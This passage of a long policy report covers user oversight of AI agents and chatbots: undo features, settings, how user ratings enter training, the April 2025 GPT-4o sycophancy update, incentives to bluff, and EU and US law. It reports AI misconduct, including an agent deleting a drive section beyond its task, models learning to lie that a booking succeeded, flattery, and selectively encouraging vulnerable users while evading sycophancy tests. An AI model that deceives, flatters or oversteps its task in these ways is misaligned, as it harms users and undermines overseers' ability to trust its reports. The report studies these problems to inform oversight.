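The list of assumptions could be more useful than these results suggest. Three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them for a task of their own. The study couldn't measure this benefit, because its questions had fixed answers that didn't depend on what the participant wanted.

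Programmers often settle for quick checks of an agent's work. Those interviewed skimmed it, relied on automated tests or, when they didn't know the subject, trusted the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The programmers also had to review the work again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

The most severe failures may also be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users, who rated as most severe the kinds of failure they thought hardest to notice, such as bypassing a security control. The users were judging written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the survey doesn't show how often users miss such failures in practice.

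### Undoing what the agent did

If the parent finds the mistake a day later, they may still be able to return the passes. Undoing an action takes less attention than interrupting the agent, because the user doesn't have to catch the error as it happens. But it works only if a way to reverse the action has been preserved.

An undo button would have been little help in two cases where AI agents did damage that they couldn't easily reverse. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear temporary files from one project, and it deleted an entire section of the drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, testing a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

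A developer therefore has to plan for mistakes before the agent acts. It could have the agent keep copies of files, delay outgoing emails for a few minutes, and prefer refundable bookings. If an action can't be undone, the agent should say so when it asks for approval. These measures take little effort from users, so they appeal even to people who think safety shouldn't depend on users.

### Steering a chatbot

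Chatbot users have gentler controls. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions, choose a personality and control what it remembers about them. OpenAI's published rules let users change most defaults, but not the few hard limits.

Users who change a model's tone, for example by asking for short answers, can easily check whether the setting has worked because they see the result immediately.

Sycophancy is harder to correct. When Mittal and colleagues asked different groups of participants about specific problems, 15 of 17 said they had used an agent that agreed with them despite contrary evidence, and 13 of 16 said they had seen excessive flattery or apology. But none of the 73 participants mentioned flattery when asked to describe a failure from memory. People who don't think of flattery as a failure are unlikely to look for a setting that reduces it.

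A blunter personality might also remove a chatbot's compliments without improving its judgement. If the chatbot stops calling a business plan "brilliant" but still overlooks the plan's main flaw, the user is no better informed and may trust the chatbot more because of its sober tone. An instruction to "challenge my ideas" has the opposite risk, that the chatbot will object to good plans as readily as bad ones.

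Users can't easily tell whether memory settings work. Wang and colleagues describe reports that ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had switched off memory and personalisation. Those users noticed only because the name appeared in the reply. If the chatbot had used an inference about their income to choose which hotels to recommend, they might never have known. Memory can also make answers less accurate, because personalisation can make sycophancy worse.

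*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype that sits beside a chatbot and estimates what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class. It bases these estimates on patterns in the model's internal activity, not on asking the model. Users can change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers change. People in a small study liked the display, said it gave them more control and used it to expose biased answers.

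A dashboard like this suits ordinary users because they are the best judges of their own age or education. It would be less useful for spotting a false statement about tax law. It could also mislead users if its estimates were wrong or left out an important inference, so a developer would have to test it before users relied on it.

### Which mistakes a setting can correct

A setting works best when users know what they want and the product can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement. Spending limits, blocked folders and time limits meet both conditions. Tone and length meet only the first, but users can usually see when the model hasn't followed the setting. An assumption about where the family lives is also easy to correct, as long as the product shows it.

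No setting can stop a model from inventing facts, because the same model writes the answers even when a user asks for accuracy. Another written instruction also cannot reliably fix a model that ignores instructions. The developer has to improve the model or add a separate check to address these failures.

Settings also do little to prevent mistakes that users don't expect. The parent can forbid purchases above $300, but is unlikely to think of forbidding the agent to guess a child's ticket price. Developers see failures across many users and can better anticipate the next one, so they should build protection against common failures into the defaults.

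The evidence on limits, stop controls and undo supports the first position, that developers must equip users, because these features let people enforce their own wishes and often only the developer can provide them. The evidence on approving individual actions supports the second position, since an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The third position has a strong argument against any law requiring approval of every action, because Anthropic replaced that default within months, apparently with a safer one. But there is little support for leaving stop controls to developers' choice, since users may not discover that a stop control doesn't work until they need it.

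To settle what else developers owe users, researchers would need to test agents on tasks where the right result depends on the user's wishes. They could ask people to record their preferences privately, insert choices that violate those preferences into the agent's work, and randomly assign participants to approve every action, approve only the important ones, or review a list of assumptions at the end. Comparing how many of these choices each group caught and reversed would show which controls work for someone like the parent, who is neither a programmer nor watching the screen.

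## What user feedback does to the next model

If the agent buys the wrong aquarium passes, the parent can return them and give the agent a thumbs-down. The rating doesn't help this family, but it may change how a later model behaves for everyone. Ratings can also carry users' oversight failures into later models, because a user who hasn't noticed an error may reward it.

### From a click to a new model

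Developers can learn from users' ratings, comments and choices between two responses shown side by side. They can also learn from behaviour, such as when users edit a draft before sending it, ask the same question again, or close the app. A developer could treat an edited draft as better than the original and a repeated question as a sign that the first answer failed. Such behaviour is harder to interpret than a rating, since people also close an app when they have what they need.

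Ratings appeal to developers because users supply them free, whereas paid annotators cost money, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. But a thumbs-down covers only one response, and the usual form of preference training needs two responses to the same request. Developers can get around this with methods that learn from single responses labelled good or bad, or by adding ratings as one signal among several. The parent's thumbs-down might reach the next model like this:

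1. The developer combines it with many other ratings and trains a reward model to predict whether a user would approve of a given response.
2. The main model generates several responses to a new request.
3. The reward model scores each response for likely approval, while other signals score it for accuracy, safety and compliance with the developer's rules.
4. The developer's software combines the scores, giving some more weight than others, and adjusts the main model accordingly.
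5. The developer tries the new model on a small group of users and compares their ratings with those of people using the old one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process much like this for ChatGPT. Users' approval can count twice, once in training and again in the trial that helps decide whether to release the model.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports that training now often includes synthetic data generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Neither the study nor OpenAI says how much weight a thumbs-up carries, so users can't tell how much their clicks matter.

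### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

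An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid response scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid response scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering response comes out ahead whenever ratings make up more than 40% of the total, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

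OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", though they had not been told to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

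Users then helped expose the fault. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, they complained that the model had become obsequious. Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person quoted "You are divine and chosen" as an example of the model's praise and objected that there was "no accountability".

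OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

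The company's accounts don't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring, or measure how much the rating signal contributed to the fault. But they do show that user feedback can help cause a problem and help expose it within the same week. Users' complaints explained what was wrong with responses that the ratings had recorded as liked.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

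### What users reward

Experiments support OpenAI's view that people rate agreeable responses highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that affirmed their actions or one that did not. Those who talked to the affirming version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

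An experiment with 804 people who read about hypothetical conflicts also found a 9% difference in rated quality. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

A 9% difference is modest. Participants each saw only one version, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over candour. They also rated it straight after the conversation, before they could find out how the other person would react, and a chatbot's rating button has the same limitation.

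Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ratings Claude's users gave between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether the conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgement with the model's, or leading the user to act against their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these.

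A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened, and users' ratings depended on whether they had noticed it. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that conflicted with their values often expressed regret, and their ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and ratings in this group were above average.

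These ratings covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give them. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

High ratings for harmful conversations need not produce a more harmful model, because developers combine ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen responses were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as responses picked at random, so the reward model neither reflected users' apparent preference for such responses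 nor corrected for it.

### When bluffing earns more than honesty

Users' ability to notice errors can affect training. Suppose users approve of 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers whose errors they miss, since the two look the same to them. They approve of only 10% of wrong answers when they notice the error, and of 40% of responses in which the model admits that it doesn't know.

Now take the questions that the model can't answer. It can bluff, which means giving a confident wrong answer, or it can admit ignorance. If users notice a share *d* of errors, the average approval for bluffing is:

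0.9 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.9 − 0.8*d*

Admitting ignorance earns 0.4. Bluffing therefore earns more until users notice 62.5% of errors.

| Errors users notice | Approval for bluffing | Approval for admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 62.5% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 26% | 40% |

Better-equipped users could reverse the incentive to bluff, but only if they noticed most errors. Even in the second round of the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only about half of the hidden defects. An oversight feature that raised the share of errors caught from 20% to 50% would help its users and make bluffing less rewarding, but a model trained only on their approval would still learn to bluff.

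Users have to notice a larger share of errors to discourage bluffing if the model sometimes guesses correctly. If a guess has a one in four chance of being right, bluffing scores better than admitting ignorance until users notice about 83% of errors. Once that chance exceeds 37.5%, bluffing scores better even if users notice every error.

A developer can change the incentive without waiting for users to get better at noticing errors. Suppose users notice 30% of errors, and the developer automatically checks some answers against known facts, so that any error in them counts as noticed. Checking about 46% of answers would raise the share of errors noticed to 62.5%. The developer could also increase the reward for admitting ignorance from 0.4 to 0.7. Admitting ignorance would then score higher than bluffing as soon as users noticed more than 25% of errors.

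Williams and colleagues trained real models under similar incentives in 2024, with other models playing the users. In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot reported it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. This matches the example when *d* is zero, because no user can notice the error before giving the rating.

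The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a setting where users discussed personal problems, mixing in standard safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

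In that setting, the researchers also tested a version where only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy did not detect the change.

The same thing could happen in the bluffing example. Suppose 98% of users notice 80% of errors and the other 2% notice none. Users then notice 78.4% of errors on average, so honesty seems to earn more than bluffing, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the incentive was safe. But a model that could tell the two groups apart would earn 0.9 by bluffing to the 2%.

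Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the models they trained were small and that their simulated users were unrealistic in some settings. Five months after their paper appeared, the GPT-4o update showed a milder version of the problem in a real product. They also explain that ratings from users can be riskier than ratings from paid annotators because a conversation reveals a great deal about the user, while the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

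Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar loop in agents. A tired user approves a plan because its summary is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next user reviews even less carefully. The agent may also learn which failures users are unlikely to inspect. Nobody has shown this loop operating in a commercial agent, but each link is plausible, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. To detect the loop, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

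### Where in training sycophancy begins

Three papers from October and November 2026 suggest that much sycophancy has causes other than users' ratings, so better ratings alone may not cure it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. After instruction tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

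OLMo 3 scored 52.9% on a test of social flattery before instruction tuning, 83.9% after it and 87.9% after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than people's preferences. If the example responses a model is trained on flatter the user, it can learn to flatter before anyone rates its answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two behaviours that other studies often combine. They asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then measured how far the suggestion moved the model:

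gap = log(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose a model gives its original answer a probability of 80% and answer B 10%, a gap of log 8, or about 2.1. If the suggestion changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the gap falls to about 0.2. The push is about 1.9, even though the model still gives its original answer. A study that counted only changed answers would miss this influence.

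On this measure, even models that had received only their initial training on large amounts of text deferred to suggestions, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. But when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their answer. The tendency to give way to objections came from later training. Every later version dropped correct answers more often, including versions with instruction tuning but no preference training.

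The two papers don't fully agree. In Yang and colleagues' test of pushback, all three models gave in more often before instruction tuning than after it. But the objections in that test included arguments and citations, not just simple doubt, which may explain why the papers' results differ.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found that people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a fact correctly.

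The exceptions depended on who was judging and what researchers asked them to do. When users made unsound moral claims or claims about other people, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Annotators from five countries, working on a project designed to study diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A developer can therefore get different preferences by changing how it collects them.

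Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, some of which rewarded responses that "validate their views". A small model trained with the instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions favouring the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

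Giving a model information about its user had a larger effect and required no further training. Adding a short profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

None of the three papers tested what happens when a developer adds ratings from a live product to its training, as OpenAI did. Their findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because if a signal had been keeping sycophancy in check, the tendency was already there. Most likely, users' ratings can strengthen a tendency that comes largely from developers' choices of data, grading instructions and features such as memory. If so, equipping users to give better feedback would help with only part of the problem.

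### Ratings, reports and public complaints

A rating takes a second to give, so developers can collect millions of them. But a thumbs-down could mean that a response was false, rude, slow, or correct but unwelcome. In a written report, the user can explain which, and can also describe harm that happened after the conversation, such as a missed flight. Written reports take more effort, though, and users can only report problems they have noticed.

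Public complaints can reveal faults that no single user would recognise. Someone whose chatbot calls their idea brilliant may believe it. If hundreds of people post the same praise for very different ideas, they can all see that the praise means little.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT detect sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users gave the same request to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed to suit them. One person running a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some pretended to be somebody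 else when asking about their own work.

These methods suit ordinary users because they don't require knowing the right answer. A person who can't judge a business plan can still notice that the chatbot praises both the plan and its opposite. But Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about flattery, so their study can't show how many users run such tests. They also did not check whether the posters' conclusions were correct.

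The loudest complaints may not represent most users. Noshin and colleagues found that some people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted the affirmation that others disliked. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became colder. A developer that simply followed public pressure could correct a model that is too affirming by making the next one too cold.

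Users could get more reliable evidence by organising an audit. For example, 200 people could each submit two business plans, one sound and one with a serious flaw agreed in advance, and record whether the chatbot mentioned the flaw. They could repeat the test after each update. This would measure a specific fault and wouldn't depend on who was angry enough to post. Users would need the developer to tell them when a model has changed, however, and OpenAI's terms forbid them to extract output automatically, which limits how large an audit they can run.

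### Whether a duty should cover feedback

A duty to equip users would have to cover how developers use feedback, as well as the controls on the screen. Problem reports are of little value if nobody acts on them, and training a model on approval that users gave by mistake can do harm.

A limited duty could require developers to disclose whether ratings affect training, and to test each new model for faults that users tend to reward, such as flattery and false claims of success. For agents, developers would also have to check users' approvals against an independent measure, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The duty would not set a fixed weight for ratings, since the right weight depends on the other signals and on how many errors users notice.

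Developers could also ask for some ratings later. A user might approve of a message to a former partner when Claude drafts it but regret sending it a week later. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and judged on long-term results, including regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the model should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections.

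Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed results are hard to train on because they are sparse and have many causes. Asking a sample of users about them a week later would be a more practical way to check immediate ratings. If a chatbot's more critical mode is optional, the people who most need it may not choose it, since Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering version more.

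A developer with a billion users could meet a duty to answer feedback by grouping similar reports, publishing the faults it has confirmed and announcing what it changed, since it could not reply to everyone personally. It could contact users directly when they may have lost money or files because of a fault. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. More detailed notes would have helped users connect the model's sudden flattery to the update.

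Publishing more about how feedback enters training could help people manipulate it. Williams and colleagues list deliberate attempts to encourage harmful behaviour among the reasons feedback goes wrong. Developers could reduce this risk by telling the public which kinds of feedback they use and showing only auditors exactly how they weight and filter it. Reading users' reports also means reading their private conversations, so users should be able to report a fault without sharing the whole conversation.

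Opponents of such a duty could point out that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong, apparently without any legal order. But in that case the flattery was obvious and the press was interested. Competition gives developers less reason to look for faults that users reward without noticing, such as the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study.

These findings favour the second position, that safety should not depend on users, because developers choose the training data, decide how much each feedback signal counts and determine which tests can block a release. They also add an argument for the first position, because equipping users to notice and report errors may improve the model for other people. That weakens the case for leaving oversight features to the market, since customers have little reason to pay for improvements that mostly help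 others. The third position is strongest on tone, where users want different things.

Nobody has measured how much a later model would improve if users were better equipped to oversee the current one. Researchers could randomly give some users source links, action records or other features that help them notice errors, and collect ratings from users with and without these features. They could then train two copies of the same model, one on each group's ratings, and count how often each copy bluffs, flatters or falsely reports success. If the copies behaved alike, the case for equipping users would have to rest on how it helps the users themselves.

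## What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act sets out in detail how companies must equip people to oversee certain AI systems. That duty takes effect in December 2027 and is meant for people who oversee AI at work, not those who use a chatbot at home. In the United States, a user whose AI agent has done damage would mostly have to rely on tort law, the rules courts use to decide when one party must compensate another for harm.

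### What Article 14 makes providers build

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, but a software company that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model is the provider of that tool.

*Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, covers high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists what the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do, with invented examples from recruitment.

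| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The recruiter knows that the tool often misreads career breaks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 70 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone the tool ranked last |
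| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the ranking without losing any applications |

The provider has to enable these things only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Still, the list covers everything Passi and Singh think an overseer needs: knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

On automation bias, the law requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it, which a provider might try to achieve with a notice or a training slide. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, much longer training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice.

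Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The maker of the recruitment tool could build an override button and recommend that a second recruiter review every rejection. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

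Like the Machinery Regulation, Article 14 treats oversight as an addition to safe design. Oversight is meant particularly to address the risk that remains after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

Nobody has yet settled how to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist would check whether the recruitment tool has an override button, while an experiment would count how many bad rankings recruiters override.

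### What deployers must do

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to supply instructions with a high-risk system. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, which circumstances could make it less accurate, how to interpret its output, and what oversight measures it needs. They are for deployers, so a recruiter who uses the system may depend on their employer to pass them on.

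Under *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could still create a risk, they must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act does not require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. This seems to overstate the gap, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. But Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources. An employer could assign one recruiter to check 300 rankings a day and claim that it had complied. A regulator would then have to show that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support".

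Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that duty in July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The European Commission had wanted to remove the companies' duty altogether, but the European Parliament refused, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The old and new versions of Article 4 both cover staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, so neither requires OpenAI to teach its customers about AI.

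### Who is left out

The parent who sends an agent to buy aquarium passes is not a deployer, because the Act's definition, quoted in guidance from the German engineering association VDE, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". A self-employed recruiter who uses the ranking tool for clients is a deployer, so they receive the instructions and must also supply the competent overseer.

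The parent's agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's main list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also count as high-risk. Shopping, travel planning and general questions fall into neither category.

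Whether a chatbot is classified as high-risk depends on its purpose. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission's guidelines don't let a provider escape the high-risk rules just by excluding such uses in its terms of service. The provider's advertising and instructions also count. Addleshaw Goddard points out that having a person check the output doesn't change the classification either. That answers part of Green's worry that a human overseer can make a bad system look acceptable.

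An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation and describe known failures, unless it had clearly prohibited high-risk use of its system.

These rules can give more protection to someone who never uses an AI system than to someone who uses one every day. A deployer must tell job applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but Articles 13 and 14 don't give a person who asks a chatbot about a rash the right to know its error rate or to have a way to stop it.

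Article 50 gives people at home a little protection. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission confirms that this rule covers chatbots and agents, though someone who has just opened ChatGPT presumably knows already. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A chatbot could comply with both rules and still give a confident, false answer about the rash.

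### When the duties start

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties on oversight but left most of the others in place.

| Duty | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (weaker since 27 July 2026) | Same |
| Document general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
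| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Providers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 also had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

The delay occurred partly because technical standards weren't ready. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official European standard, so a standard on human oversight could largely determine what "effective" means. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

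Many high-risk systems will be exempt even after the new dates. Those already on the market don't have to comply until their providers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could sell the same design for years without meeting Article 14.

### What developers of general-purpose models must document

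ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on what the Act calls general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers have separate duties under Article 53, whether or not anyone uses the models for high-risk work.

| Document | Who receives it | What it must reveal about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | EU and national authorities, on request | The results of the developer's evaluations |
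| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Enough for a good understanding of the model's limitations |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Nothing |

The public therefore gets the document least useful for oversight. Even the companies that build on a model may learn little about its mistakes. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum they must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its number of parameters and the kind of data it was trained on. The list does not include error rates or calibration, and these companies don't have to pass on what they learn to their own customers. Developers that publish their weights under an open licence can skip the first two documents unless the Act classes their model as a systemic risk.

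Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if the model's developer breaks these rules. The 2026 amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. If the EU later required developers to equip ordinary users to oversee models, it would already have a regulator that can fine the largest developers.

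### When a user in the United States could sue

American tort law has no special rule for user oversight, so a user suing over a missing oversight feature would have to bring an existing kind of claim. The details vary by state.

- **Design defect.** The user argues that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. An agent that deletes files permanently when it could have moved them to a bin is a plausible example. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
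- **Failure to warn.** The user argues that the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give an adequate warning. A developer that knows its agent often ignores spending limits might have to tell users.
- **Negligence.** The user argues that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The claim concerns the developer's conduct, such as releasing an agent without testing its stop button.

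A warning doesn't always excuse an unsafe design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American product liability law, says that a manufacturer should adopt a safer design where it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning to address a significant risk. Safety engineers also rank safer design above warnings.

Tort law covers injury and property damage better than it covers lost money. If the agent buys the wrong aquarium passes, most courts would treat it as a contract dispute, and OpenAI's contract caps what the company would have to pay. Lost photographs are harder to classify because courts disagree about whether data is property.

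European users will soon have stronger legal protection when software destroys their files. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, and stops companies from excluding this liability in their contracts. A parent who lost family photographs would still have to prove that the agent was defective.

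### Whether a missing feature is negligent

A well-known test for negligence comes from a case about a missing overseer. In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

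*B* < *P* × *L*

He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Courts rarely put real figures into the formula, but it shows which facts matter.

Suppose an agent has a one in 2,000 chance each year of wrongly deleting a user's files, and the average loss is $2,000, so the expected loss is $1 per user per year. The developer could add a preview that lists the files before the agent deletes them, for 20 cents per user. If the preview prevented every loss, leaving it out would clearly be negligent.

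But a preview prevents a loss only when the user notices the mistake. If users catch a share *d* of wrong deletions, the test becomes:

*B* < *d* × *P* × *L*

| Wrong deletions users catch | Expected loss prevented per user | Is it more than the 20-cent cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | Yes |
| 50% | $0.50 | Yes |
| 20% | $0.20 | Equal |
| 13.6% | $0.14 | No |

The last row uses the rate at which paid testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If users did no better with the preview than without it, the developer would have a good argument for leaving it out.

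The user's time is also part of the burden. If the preview appears 50 times a year and takes five seconds to read, it uses about four minutes. At $15 an hour, that costs about $1.04, more than the whole expected loss. If the preview appears only before the two largest deletions of the year, the cost falls to about 4 cents.

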